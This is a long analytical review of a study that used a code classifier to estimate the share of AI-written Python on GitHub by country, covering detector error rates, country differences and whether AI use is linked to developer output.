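Daniotti et al. report that the classifier still worked on code from newer LLMs, with "somewhat lower accuracy". The main text gives no figures, but the archive includes the classifier's scores for code from Claude Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The first three models came out in 2025 and DeepSeek V3 in the last week of 2024, so they wrote almost none of the code in the study. They can stand in for models that did, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became popular with programmers in the second half of 2024. Claude and DeepSeek are harder tests than o3 and GPT-4.1, which come from OpenAI, like the models used for the training data.

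Lower accuracy on unfamiliar models would have only a modest effect on the 29% figure unless the drop were large. If half of the AI-written functions in late 2024 came from unfamiliar models and the classifier caught only 80% of those, the true American share would be 31.8%, given the other rates from the worked example.

An independent experiment suggests how large the loss can be. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two models to make AI-written files, much as the GitHub study made its functions. They trained several detectors on the output of four LLMs and tested them on the output of four others. The macro-F1 of a detector that used CodeBERT, the predecessor of the model in the GitHub study, fell from 72.2% on the familiar LLMs to 64.9% on the new ones. (An F1 score combines the share of a class that a detector finds with the share of its labels for that class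 that are right, and macro-F1 is the average over the classes.) Xu and colleagues' own detector scored no lower on the new LLMs. It compares the probabilities that two versions of a language model give each token, one version trained further on AI-written files and the other on human-written files.

Some models' code is also harder to detect than others'. In one test in *AICD Bench*, researchers trained a detector to identify which family of models wrote each piece of code, or whether a person did. It labeled less than 1% of OpenAI's code as human, but 14.5% of DeepSeek's and 47.6% of StarCoder's. The StarCoder models were trained mainly on open-source code that people wrote. OpenAI also trained the model behind the first version of Copilot on public code from GitHub, which is another reason to suspect that the American figure of 5% for 2022 is too low.

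The DeepSeek result matters for China, where developers had more reason to use local models. But correcting for it could not close the gap with the United States. If the classifier caught 80% of AI-written functions in China and 95% elsewhere, China's share would rise from 12% to 14.6%.

Deliberately altering AI-written code to look human would also lower the estimate. *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, about its researchers' work on detection, reports that off-the-shelf detectors struggle with such code. Most developers on GitHub have little reason to disguise their code, although students handing in coursework might.

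### Code from real requests

A classifier trained on code that LLMs wrote from tidy descriptions could learn to recognise code produced that way and do poorly on other AI-written code.

Xu and colleagues tested two detectors built on pretrained code models, as the GitHub classifier is, on a collection of human-written and AI-written code that other researchers had made. The detectors had ROC AUCs of 0.47 and 0.50, no better than guessing. After training on part of that collection, both reached 0.99. Xu and colleagues concluded that most of the differences between human-written and AI-written code in such collections are specific to how the researchers generated the AI-written code.

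This makes the other check by Daniotti et al. more important than the one on newer models. They ran the classifier on code from WildChat, a collection of 1 million conversations with ChatGPT. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, gathered them by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. The users wrote the requests in their own words, for their own purposes. Daniotti et al. again report somewhat lower accuracy, but the drop was much smaller than the collapse Xu and colleagues saw.

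WildChat still differs from GitHub. Its users were not necessarily developers, and it records what ChatGPT wrote, not what people saved after editing. It also contains no Copilot suggestions, which depend on the code already in the developer's file.

According to the paper, retraining the classifier on code from newer LLMs improves its accuracy further. Anyone extending the study beyond 2024 would need to retrain it and then measure both error rates again, because retraining can also change how often the classifier flags human-written code.

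Both checks use code that AI wrote, so they measure the detector's true positive rate but not its false positive rate, which affects the 29% figure more.

### Unusual human code

If the human-written code on GitHub is more varied than the human examples in the training data, the classifier may flag too much of it as AI-written and so overestimate the AI share.

*Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) presents a large collection built to test detectors under such conditions. It contains more than a million code samples in seven programming languages, including AI-written code from 43 models. The samples cover solutions to algorithmic problems, general open-source software and research code. According to MBZUAI, a detector trained only on algorithmic problems did worse on the other two kinds, and the reverse was also true.

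*AICD Bench* extends Droid to 2 million samples, 77 models and nine languages. In its main test, the researchers trained detectors on algorithmic code in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on code that varied in language and kind of programming. The scores are averages over all the detectors.

| Test code | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar languages, algorithmic problems | 0.63 |
| New languages, algorithmic problems | 0.42 |
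| Familiar languages, other software | 0.20 |
| New languages, other software | 0.21 |

Random guessing would score 0.46 on the test as a whole. Changing the kind of programming lowered the detectors' scores more than changing the language did, and when the kind of programming was already unfamiliar, a new language made no further difference.

All the detectors mislabelled some of the same human-written samples as AI-written, but every AI-written sample was caught by at least one detector. The researchers read the misclassified human code and found no consistent signs of AI writing, such as wordy comments or repetitive patterns. They concluded that the detectors had flagged it because it fell outside the range of human code in the training data.

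This problem should affect the GitHub study less, because the study covers only Python and most of its human examples are a random sample of functions from GitHub. If 2% of those functions were bizarre, the measured false positive rate already includes the mistakes they cause. The risk is in code that was rare or absent in 2018 and common in 2024, such as programs that send requests to LLMs, because the classifier was trained without human-written examples of them.

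Some evidence also suggests that a false positive rate can carry over to new code. Xu and colleagues used one collection of files to set their detectors' cutoffs, so that the detectors would flag 1% of human-written files. They then ran the detectors on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, treating all of them as human-written. The detectors flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of these files, slightly below the 1% target.

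That result holds for whole files. When Xu and colleagues classified blocks of eight lines, they got false positives on 9.9% of the blocks, and on 17.3% of lines when they classified single lines. Functions are often closer in length to the blocks than to the files, so the classifier in the GitHub study has less evidence for each function. Its false positive rate could be stable even if it is high, but the test on old repositories can't show whether any detector's rate stayed the same up to 2024.

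### Changes in human style since 2018

Python programmers have changed their habits since the human examples were written. For example, Python added f-strings, a short way of inserting values into text, at the end of 2016. In 2018 many projects still avoided them because their code had to run on older versions of Python. ChatGPT uses them routinely. A classifier that compares human code from 2018 with ChatGPT's could therefore treat an f-string as a sign of AI and flag more human-written functions as people adopted the feature, which would make the estimated AI share too high in later years.

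Automatic formatters are another possible cause. Programs such as Black rearrange spacing and line breaks to fit a standard, which can make a careless programmer's code look as neat as an LLM's. When Xu and colleagues tested a simple detector that used only spaces and line breaks, its average ROC AUC was 0.60, not far above guessing. Standardising the layout of all the files lowered their own detector's score by only 0.035. The GitHub classifier is a different model, but formatters alone are unlikely to have distorted its results much.

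Comments helped Xu and colleagues' detector more than code did. It reached 0.79 using only the comments, 0.74 using only the code, and 0.84 using both. If the GitHub classifier relies on comments to a similar degree, it may flag a function that a developer wrote alone and then asked ChatGPT to document. AICD Bench found that variable names are also an important cue. People can pick up naming and commenting habits from the code they read, and since 2022 they have read a lot of AI-written code.

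Daniotti et al. added the two HumanEval sets to bring in more recent human code, but the sets are too small and too old to correct for such changes. The results of AICD Bench also suggest that a detector's performance on programming exercises like these is a poor guide to its performance on other software.

Better evidence is hard to find because nothing in a function committed in 2024 proves that a person wrote it. Researchers could pay programmers to write functions under supervision without AI. If the classifier flagged 10% of 500 such functions, the researchers would know its current false positive rate for that kind of code to within about 2.6 percentage points. The near-zero American share for 2020 is good evidence that the false positive rate was low before AI tools spread, but there is no equivalent evidence for the end of the period.

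The Chinese results do put a rough limit on the problem. Suppose that developers in China used no AI at all, and that their 12% came entirely from changes in human style. Suppose also that American style changed by the same amount. Then 12% of the functions that Americans wrote themselves would count as AI-written, and the true American share *y* would satisfy

29% = *y* + 12% × (1 − *y*),

which gives *y* = 19%. This holds whatever the classifier's error rates are, as long as they are the same in both countries. Chinese developers certainly used some AI, so a change in style that both countries shared must have had a smaller effect than this. The limit would fail only if human style moved towards that of LLMs much faster in the United States than in China.

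### Functions that are part human and part AI

Functions that mix human and AI writing can push the estimate either way, depending on how often the classifier flags them.

Two of the independent tests seem to conflict on how detectors handle mixed code. In *AICD Bench*, the best detector assigned each sample one of four labels: human, AI, hybrid or adversarial (AI-written code made to look human). It labelled 58% of the hybrid samples as AI, 39% as hybrid and only 2% as human. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that detectors often missed the AI-written parts of mixed files. The table gives macro-F1 for the CodeBERT detector and for Xu and colleagues' own, with cutoffs that flag 1% of human-written files.

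| What the AI did | CodeBERT | Xu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a whole file from a description | 72.2% | 89.1% |
| Rewrote a whole file with the original in view | 69.1% | 87.4% |
| Reorganised passages of a human-written file | 50.6% | 63.1% |
| Completed a file that a person had started | 40.6% | 50.0% |
| Filled gaps in a human-written file | 41.6% | 45.3% |

A detector that labelled every file as human-written would score between 33% and 40%, so CodeBERT was close to useless on the last two kinds of file.

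The amount of human writing left probably explains this. Many of the hybrids in AICD Bench are human programs that an LLM rewrote, and a complete rewrite looks like AI-written code even if a person worked out the logic. When an LLM adds to a file, most of the human text remains, and the new lines tend to match it because the LLM copies the names and layout of the surrounding code.

Files that mix human and AI code are hardest to detect when the AI-written parts are small and scattered. In HybridCodeAuthorship, a set of files in which LLMs replaced parts of human-written code, AI wrote 21% of the typical file, usually in stretches of about two lines. CodeBERT had a ROC AUC of 0.59 at telling which files contained AI-written code, and the best detector reached 0.79. None of the detectors was very good at finding the individual AI-written lines.

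The GitHub classifier probably does better than this, since functions are shorter than files and two AI-written lines make up more of the text, but it should err in the same direction. It will usually count an old function that ChatGPT has rewritten as AI-written, which makes the estimate too high as a measure of code that AI wrote unaided. The estimate is also too low as a measure of code written with AI help, because the classifier will often count a new function as human if the developer accepted only a few lines from Copilot. Someone who takes Copilot's suggestions a line at a time may therefore add less to the 29% than someone who pastes in whole functions from ChatGPT, even if AI writes the same number of lines for both.

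## How do countries differ, and why?

At the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. Daniotti et al. used the same classifier and correction for all six countries, so their figures are easier to compare than those from national surveys, which cover different periods and weight their samples differently. Survey respondents may also hide their use of AI at work. The comparison assumes that the classifier makes mistakes equally often in every country. If it doesn't, the Russian and Chinese figures would be the most distorted, because low shares are more sensitive to such errors.

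### Six paths

The United States took an early lead in the share of Python code written by AI and kept it through the end of the data. France and Germany followed. India lagged at first, then rose quickly from 2023 and finished three percentage points behind Germany. The shares for Russia and China also rose, but more slowly.

The price of the tools may partly explain India's path. Copilot was the main coding tool before ChatGPT, and GitHub charged $10 a month for it once the free preview ended in 2022. That is a much larger expense for a programmer in India than for one in California. ChatGPT, released that November, had a free version. Daniotti et al. don't test this explanation. GitHub also gave students and the maintainers of popular projects free access to Copilot, so price can't have been an obstacle for everyone.

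Daniotti et al. describe the American lead as shrinking, but that depends on whether the lead is measured as a ratio or a difference. If the American share rose from 20% to 29% in a year while another country's rose from 7% to 12%, the ratio between them would fall from almost 3 to 2.4, but the gap would grow from 13 percentage points to 17. The description fits India best, since India started late and ended 9 points behind the United States. China ended 17 points behind and was not obviously catching up.

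### How the researchers placed developers in countries

The locations come from an optional field in GitHub profiles, where users can type anything. The preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* reports that these locations closely match those based on users' IP addresses (the numerical addresses of their internet connections), but this check covers only the total number of users in each country, so it can't show that each developer is assigned to the right country.

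IP addresses can also give the wrong country. Many people in China reach foreign websites through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server in another country. For these users, the profile is probably more reliable.

A profile shows only the last location a developer entered, so an engineer who moved from Bangalore to Seattle in 2023 and updated their profile would count as American for the whole period. The figures also reflect where developers live rather than where they come from, so the American share includes the work of many Indian and Chinese programmers.

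Outside the United States, the researchers drew a new sample of 2,000 developers per country each year, so each country's curve combines data from different groups of people. These samples are enough to estimate a national share, but the study's results on output cover only Americans because they require following the same developers over time.

The samples are also small enough for chance to matter. Suppose that 500 of a country's 2,000 developers committed functions in the last quarter of 2024, and that their AI shares had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The country's average would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points, and the difference between two such countries would have a margin of about 3.7. On these assumptions, the American lead over France is too large to be due to chance, but the order of France and Germany could easily be, as could the three-point gaps between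 Germany and India and between Russia and China.

### Who is missing

Developers who state no location are missing from every country's figure. If they use AI more, all the shares are too low, but the comparison between countries is distorted only if the omission affects some more than others. That difference would have to be very large to close the gap between China and the United States. If half of China's Python functions came from developers with no stated location, AI would have to write 46% of those functions to raise China's average to the US figure of 29%.

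The estimate for China also leaves out Gitee, a Chinese site similar to GitHub that many of the country's programmers use. Daniotti et al. warn that this may distort the estimate but don't say in which direction. Chinese developers who publish on GitHub already use a foreign site, so they may be more likely than others to have a VPN and an account with a foreign AI company. In that case, the share for all Chinese developers would be below 12%. But developers on Gitee may have taken up Chinese AI tools earlier, which would raise the share. Running the classifier on a sample of public Gitee projects would help show whether 12% is too high or too low.

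Countries may also differ in how experienced their developers are on GitHub. In the United States, newcomers to the site had an AI share of 37% and the most experienced users 27%, so a country with many newcomers should have a higher share. This could explain some of India's rise if many Indian developers were new to GitHub. But it can't explain the whole gap between the United States and China, because a difference of this size would account for only 10 of the 17 points even if every American in the data were a newcomer and every Chinese developer were among the most experienced.

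### What other country figures count

Microsoft and Anthropic both publish figures on AI use by country, but neither measures the share of code that AI writes. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product for any purpose during the period. The table shows Microsoft's estimates next to the GitHub study's.

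| | AI share of new Python functions, end of 2024 | People using generative AI, first half of 2025 | People using generative AI, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| France | 24% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Germany | 23% | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| India | 20% | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Russia | 15% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| China | 12% | 15.4% | 16.4% |

The American figures are similar only by coincidence, because one is a share of functions and the others are shares of people. The rankings are more informative. India, Russia and China rank below the other three countries on both measures, but the United States ranks first for code and well behind France for general use. It ranked 21st in the world for general use in early 2026. It was still 21st in the second quarter, when its figure rose to 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's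 next update.

Microsoft starts from anonymous usage data and adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The data come mainly from Windows computers and from Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). They only partly cover Apple devices. Microsoft also lacked consolidated data for Russia and China, so its figures for those two countries are rough.

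The Anthropic Economic Index instead uses samples of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. When Anthropic added countries to the index, the United States accounted for 21.6% of use, with India second. To compare countries of different sizes, Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. In February 2026, the United States was among the top six on this measure, along with Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Canada, according to Anthropic.

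A low national average can hide heavy use of AI among programmers, which helps to explain why India's programmers are so close to Germany's in their use of AI when its population uses it about half as much. In a sample of almost a million Claude conversations from November 2025, Anthropic found that India accounted for 5.8% of use but ranked only 101st of 116 countries per head. Software work made up 45.2% of India's tasks, the highest proportion of any country. More than half of India's use came from four regions with large technology industries, including Delhi and Karnataka, where Bangalore is.

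The index can't do the same for China or Russia, because Anthropic blocks access from both. The index also locates users by IP address, so a programmer in Beijing who uses Claude through a VPN in Singapore would count as a user in Singapore.

### Blocked services, censorship and VPNs

Daniotti et al. suggest that Russia and China lag because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve users there and because censorship limits what people can use locally. Users can get around both obstacles with VPNs.

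The ranking fits the explanation that restricted access lowers AI use. Russia and China have the lowest shares of the six countries and are the only two where OpenAI prohibits ChatGPT. Income is unlikely to be the reason, since both are richer per head than India. But these are only two countries, and they differ from the other four in many ways besides access.

The best evidence against the explanation comes from the paper that Daniotti et al. cite on VPNs. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) estimated how often scientists used ChatGPT to write the abstracts of their preprints. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts from before its release and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. When they ran the classifier on newer preprints, use was higher in countries where OpenAI prohibited ChatGPT than where it was legal, and highest in China.

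Scientists in China were probably not using a legal domestic substitute, because the gap appeared before Baidu opened Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, to the public on 31 August 2023. Opening a ChatGPT account at the time required an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country, and many scientists evidently got both.

Bao and colleagues also checked whether their classifier made more mistakes in some countries than in others. They looked at abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, when almost every detection had to be a false positive. In biology and medicine, the classifier flagged 2.4% of these abstracts from countries without access and 2.0% from countries with it. In the other fields, which ranged from physics to economics, it flagged 2.8% and 4.5% respectively, so errors can't explain the higher use in China. The GitHub study's data archive allows a similar test because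 it has a corrected AI share for each country and year. If the classifier works equally well everywhere, the shares for 2019 and 2020 should be close to zero in all six countries.

Perhaps scientists in the blocked countries needed ChatGPT more, because they write in a foreign language, and would have used it even more without the restrictions. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still higher in those with restrictions. The researchers concluded that geographical blocks had failed in science and possibly in other fields.

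Blocks could still hold back programmers more than scientists. A scientist can polish an abstract in one visit to a chatbot, whereas a programmer may want help dozens of times a day inside a code editor, and each request depends on a working VPN. Companies may also be less willing than individuals to break a provider's rules. The preprint similarly describes sanctions as a weak barrier for individuals but possibly a stronger one for coding inside firms. Scientists abroad also have difficulty with English, whereas Python is the same for programmers everywhere.

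On 9 July 2024, after detecting continued traffic from China, OpenAI took further steps to block its API, which other programs, including coding tools, use to send requests to its models. If access matters, the Chinese share should have grown more slowly after that date, relative to shares elsewhere. This offers a possible test, but the GitHub data cover less than six months after the change, and a sample of 2,000 developers a year may be too small to detect a modest slowdown.

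The researchers can't separate the effect of the providers' blocks from that of Chinese censorship, because both applied to the same people over the same years. They would need a country where only one of the two changed. Italy, for example, banned ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023, but it isn't among the six countries in the study.

The study also can't show how much VPNs matter, because the classifier doesn't identify which model wrote a function. China's 12% may include code from ChatGPT used through a VPN, code from Chinese models, and human code that the classifier flagged by mistake. A detector that recognised families of models, like the one tested in AICD Bench, could give a rough breakdown.

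### The home of the leading models

Wachs said in the Complexity Science Hub's press release that the American lead was no surprise, because the leading LLMs come from the United States. American developers may have heard of the tools earlier, and their employers may have been quicker to pay for them.

However, developing models at home was not enough to put a country ahead. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing released the coding model CodeGeeX in 2022, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its first coding model in November 2023. China still had the lowest share of the six a year later. France is home to Mistral, one of Europe's best-known AI companies, but its share was only a percentage point above Germany's.

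The United States may stand out because its companies built the best models, but the data can't separate this advantage from its high salaries, large software industry and use of English as its main language. No other country in the study is home to the companies behind those models, so there is nothing to compare it with. Microsoft's figures suggest that any home advantage is limited to certain groups, such as programmers, since 20 countries had a higher proportion of AI users than the United States in early 2026.

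Language may also matter, although Daniotti et al. don't discuss it. Microsoft reports that on a general knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 70% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Japanese. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 89% and 80%. Microsoft says the models' better Japanese helped raise AI use in Japan. Developers there uploaded code to GitHub 129% more often in early 2026 than a year before, compared with 78% worldwide. A similar improvement could have helped programmers who describe what they want in Russian, Chinese or German. It would matter less for Copilot's line-by-line suggestions, which are based mostly on the code already in the file.

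### Regulation

The preprint suggests regulation as another reason for the American lead, but the published paper leaves it out of its explanation. The preprint cites two studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, so the argument applies mainly to France and Germany. Strict rules could have made European companies reluctant to send their code to an American AI provider.

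France and Germany are both subject to the GDPR, and their shares are five or six percentage points below that of the United States, which is consistent with regulation slowing adoption. But anything else the two countries have in common would fit equally well. Microsoft estimates that in the first half of 2025, a far higher proportion of people used AI in France than in the United States or in Germany, which has the same privacy law as France. This is also evidence against regulation being a general obstacle to AI use.

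A better test would compare the two countries with similar ones outside the EU, such as Canada or Australia. If developers there also trailed the Americans by about five points, the GDPR would be an unlikely cause of the gap. The study includes no such country, so it can't separate the effect of European law from other advantages that American developers have.

### China since DeepSeek

Wachs expected DeepSeek and other Chinese models to close the gap with the United States quickly. DeepSeek removed several obstacles for Chinese developers. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* notes that DeepSeek offered a free chatbot and released its model under an open-source licence. Programmers in China could use the chatbot without a VPN or a foreign phone number. Companies with suitable computers could run the model themselves, without sending their code to anyone else.

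Microsoft found that DeepSeek was most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. China and Russia also had the lowest shares in the GitHub study, as one would expect if limited access had been holding them back. But Microsoft's finding covers all AI use, and doesn't show how many people used DeepSeek for programming or whether they had previously used ChatGPT through a VPN.

Microsoft's broader figures seem to contradict Wachs's prediction. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by five points in the United States and by one point in China, so the gap grew from 10.9 points to 14.9. In the last quarter of that period, China's figure rose by only 0.1 points, the smallest increase of any economy Microsoft lists.

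That near-standstill probably appears because Microsoft's data come largely from its own products and miss much of what people do with Chinese apps. A real one is hard to believe when several companies in China were promoting free chatbots. The figures therefore don't show that the gap in general use has widened, and they don't directly measure AI use in coding.

It is still unclear whether the gap in coding between the United States and China has closed. Researchers could find out by running a retrained classifier on new code from both countries, including code on Gitee. To close the gap, China would have to catch up with an American share that has probably risen well above 29%. If AI now wrote 60% of new Python functions in the United States, for example, the American share would have about doubled since 2024, and the Chinese share would have to have grown fivefold to match it.

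## Do developers produce more when they use more AI?

American developers made slightly more commits in the quarters when AI wrote more of their code. Daniotti et al. estimate that a rise in a developer's AI share from zero to 29% is associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. The evidence that AI use caused the extra commits is weaker than the evidence that the two rise together, although the paper's abstract treats the extra commits as a result of using AI.

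### The regression

Heavy and light users of AI differ in other ways too, so comparing their output directly would be misleading. An enthusiast who tries every new tool would probably commit more code than a colleague even without AI. The researchers therefore compare each developer with themselves at other times, using a fixed-effects regression. The preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* gives the equation:

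log(*N*ᵢₜ + 1) = *β* × *y*ᵢₜ + *η*ᵢ + *τ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

- *N*ᵢₜ is the number of commits that developer *i* made in quarter *t*. Because of the logarithm, the model works in percentages, so a rise from 10 commits to 11 counts about as much as a rise from 100 to 110. The added 1 is there because zero has no logarithm.
- *y*ᵢₜ is the developer's AI share in that quarter, after correction for the classifier's errors.
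- *β* is the number the researchers want. Multiplied by a change in AI share, it gives the approximate proportional change in commits.
- *ηᵢ* is the developer effect, a separate number for each person. It absorbs whatever stays the same about them, such as talent or a habit of committing often.
- *τₜ* is the quarter effect, which absorbs whatever changes for everyone at once, such as a lull at Christmas.
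- *ε*ᵢₜ is everything else that made the developer more or less active in that quarter.

An example with two developers and two quarters shows how *β* is calculated. Suppose Ana and Ben each make 50 commits in the spring without AI. In the autumn, AI writes 29% of Ana's functions and she makes 55 commits, while Ben uses no AI and makes 53. Ben's increase represents the general trend, so *β* depends only on the difference between their increases. The natural logarithm of Ana's commits rises by 0.0953 and that of Ben's by 0.0583. Dividing the difference of 0.037 by the 0.29 change in Ana's AI share gives a *β* of about 0.13.

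The preprint's version of the regression uses 287,110 observations, each covering one developer in one quarter. The average developer appears in only about four quarters. A quarter without commits has no AI share, so the regression can't include it. If ChatGPT brought a lapsed programmer back to GitHub, the regression would miss the increase from zero commits to the first few.

### One developer's AI share

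A national AI share is calculated from a huge number of functions, but one developer may write only a handful in a quarter. According to the preprint, the researchers therefore put each developer's functions in date order and averaged the corrected AI share over a moving window of eight functions, advancing one function at a time. A developer with 20 functions has 13 such windows.

They then matched each commit, including those with no new functions, to the window with the closest average date. A documentation fix in March, for example, is assigned the AI share of the functions that the developer wrote around March. The average of these shares over all the developer's commits in a quarter is *y*ᵢₜ.

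For less active developers, the estimated share for one quarter partly reflects code they wrote in the quarter before or after. Someone who writes three functions a quarter, for example, needs about eight months to fill one window.

### What 3.6% means

The published estimate implies a coefficient of about 0.12, as in the example of Ana and Ben. A 3.6% increase in commits raises their logarithm by 0.035, and 0.035 divided by 0.29 is 0.12. A developer who normally makes 50 commits a quarter would make about two more per quarter after going from no AI to 29%. If the relationship held up to 100% AI use, the increase would be about 13%, but 100% is far above the average use the researchers observed.

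Daniotti et al. found the same 3.6% increase in commits that change several files and in commits that add a library. Changing several files usually requires the developer to understand how parts of a project fit together, and adding a library usually means that the program gains a new function. If developers had only made more trivial corrections, these commits would not have increased as much as the rest. The gains come entirely from experienced developers.

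The preprint's abstract gives a smaller increase of 2.4% at 30% AI use. Its results table lists a coefficient of 0.073 with a standard error of 0.014, which works out at 2.2%. The published coefficient of 0.12 lies outside the preprint's 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 0.046 to 0.100. The estimated gain in output grew by half between the two versions, though the American AI share hardly changed. The researchers' choices about data and method evidently affect this result more than the confidence interval suggests.

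### New combinations of libraries

Developers who used more AI also tried more new combinations of libraries. The model predicts 2.7% more new combinations at 29% AI use than at zero. In the preprint, a combination counts as new if it doesn't appear in the developer's earlier commits, going back to 2019.

Daniotti et al. read this as exploration because most libraries serve a particular purpose. The preprint's examples are numpy for numerical work, matplotlib for charts and django for websites. If someone who has only used numpy and matplotlib adds django, they are probably building a website to show their charts. Earlier research on Python projects also treated new combinations of libraries as a sign of innovation, and Daniotti et al. follow that approach.

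The increase could also come from LLMs adding obscure libraries that nobody needed. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 5,000 most common libraries. They also sorted libraries into 124 broad categories, so that replacing one charting library with another would no longer count as new. Neither check changed the results much.

However, new combinations of libraries rose by less than commits did. If commits increase by 3.6% and new combinations by 2.7%, the number of new combinations per commit falls by almost 1%. That fall is too small to mean much, especially as the preprint's regressions for new libraries use a smaller sample than its regression for commits. But there is no sign that developers tried more new combinations per commit, so they may have tried more overall simply because they wrote more code.

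The preprint went further and claimed that AI also leads to combinations that are new to everyone. The table shows the preprint's estimates for both kinds of novelty.

| | Coefficient | Standard error | Increase at 30% AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries new to the developer | 0.070 | 0.027 | 2.1% |
| Combinations new to the developer | 0.108 | 0.032 | 3.3% |
| Libraries new to the whole dataset | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.5% |
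| Combinations new to the whole dataset | 0.098 | 0.029 | 3.0% |

By these estimates, developers with more AI help didn't use significantly more libraries that were new to the dataset, but they did combine known ones in ways that hadn't appeared in it before. The published paper doesn't stress this result and discusses only individual innovation. A combination that is new to the dataset may also already exist elsewhere, since the dataset leaves out private code and most of the world's programmers.

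It is unclear how much the developers learned. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, distinguish the languages in which a developer can deliver working code from those they can write unaided. They followed 5,346 GitHub users who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages in a developer's work rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 before. Quispe and Xu don't claim that anyone learned those languages. Similarly, a developer who accepts a ChatGPT function that imports django may know little more about django afterwards. They also found that the lasting part of the increase came from a larger volume of work, not from more languages per commit.

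### The problem of new projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) treats the link between AI use and commits as causal, citing the preprint as showing that moving to 30% AI use "raises quarterly commits by 2.4%". The regression can't establish causation, because its developer and quarter effects don't control for changes that affect one developer at a particular time.

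Starting a new project can raise both a developer's AI use and her output. A developer who starts one in January has to write many functions from scratch, and may ask ChatGPT for a lot of them because there is no existing code to fit in with. She commits every day and imports libraries she has never needed before. Her AI share, her commits and her new combinations of libraries would all rise that quarter even if ChatGPT saved her no time.

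Quispe and Xu face the same problem. A developer who decides to write an application in Rust may install Claude Code because Rust is unfamiliar, so the tool and the language appear together. When they excluded every commit that credited Claude as a co-author, about two-thirds of the increase in languages remained, so, they point out, the increase can't just be the agent's own output. But this result is also consistent with new projects causing much of the increase, since developers would then use the new languages in their own commits too. They call their estimates associations, not definitive causal effects.

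The 3.6% estimate could also be too low. Some developers may turn to AI when they are short of time or stuck on a hard problem, and so commit less in the quarters when they use it most.

Developers tend to adopt coding tools during busy spells, so a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates what the tools do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, addresses this by pairing each adopter with someone who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The researchers tested the method on GitHub Pro subscriptions and Dockerfiles (instructions for packaging a program so that it runs on other machines), neither of which has anything to do with AI. Developers probably take these up in busy spells as well, but the estimated effects on output were very small, which suggests the pairing removes most of the bias.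 The regression in the Complexity Science Hub study has no equivalent safeguard.

GitHub's *Inside the research*, an interview about a study of Copilot, describes stronger evidence that AI causes developers to explore. The researchers used a ranking of open-source developers with a threshold for access to the tool. Developers just above and just below the threshold should be alike in most respects, including how likely they are to be starting a project. Those with access tried more programming languages that were new to them. The finding concerns languages, not libraries, and GitHub sells Copilot, but new projects are much less likely to explain this result.

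The archive *Data from* would allow a partial test for the GitHub study. It breaks down each developer's commits and AI share by project and quarter, so researchers could look only at projects that a developer had already worked on for some time. If commits to those projects also rose with AI use, new projects could not be the whole explanation.

### The placebo test

The preprint also reports a check for possible bias from the classifier's mistakes. Developers may write more routine code in busy quarters, and the classifier may be more likely to mistake routine code for AI-written code. In that case, estimated AI use and commits would rise together even if everyone wrote their own code.

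To test whether the classifier's mistakes are related to a developer's output, the researchers reran the regression on data from before 2022, when almost every detection was a false positive. If the two are unrelated, the coefficient should be zero. For commits, it was −0.108 with a standard error of 0.086, which is not significantly different from zero.

The test is too imprecise to be very reassuring. It has 60,881 observations, about a fifth as many as the main regression, and its standard error is larger than the main estimate of 0.073. If the classifier's mistakes had created a false effect of 0.073, enough to explain the whole result, that effect would have been statistically significant in this test only about one time in seven.

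The negative estimate is somewhat reassuring. Its 95% confidence interval (−0.28 to 0.06) just excludes a false effect as large as 0.073. But the researchers calculated the standard error by grouping the data by quarter, and there are at most 12 quarters before 2022. Standard errors based on so few groups tend to be too small, so the correct interval is probably wider.

For new combinations of libraries, the placebo coefficient was 0.066, more than half the main estimate of 0.108. It isn't significant either, but its confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.15. That range includes both zero and 0.108, so the classifier's mistakes could account for none or all of the preprint's result on exploration.

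Even a large and precise placebo test would not rule out bias from new projects. Nobody who started a project in 2019 could ask ChatGPT for help, so new projects could distort the later estimates without affecting the earlier ones. According to the preprint, its design is "not optimized for identifying causal effects".

### Why measurement error shrinks the estimate

Daniotti et al. argue that their estimates are probably too low, because eight functions give only a rough idea of how much AI a developer uses. With the true and false positive rates from the worked example (95% and 10%), estimates for a developer whose real AI share stayed at 29% would have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The estimate might be 10% in one window and 50% in a later one by chance.

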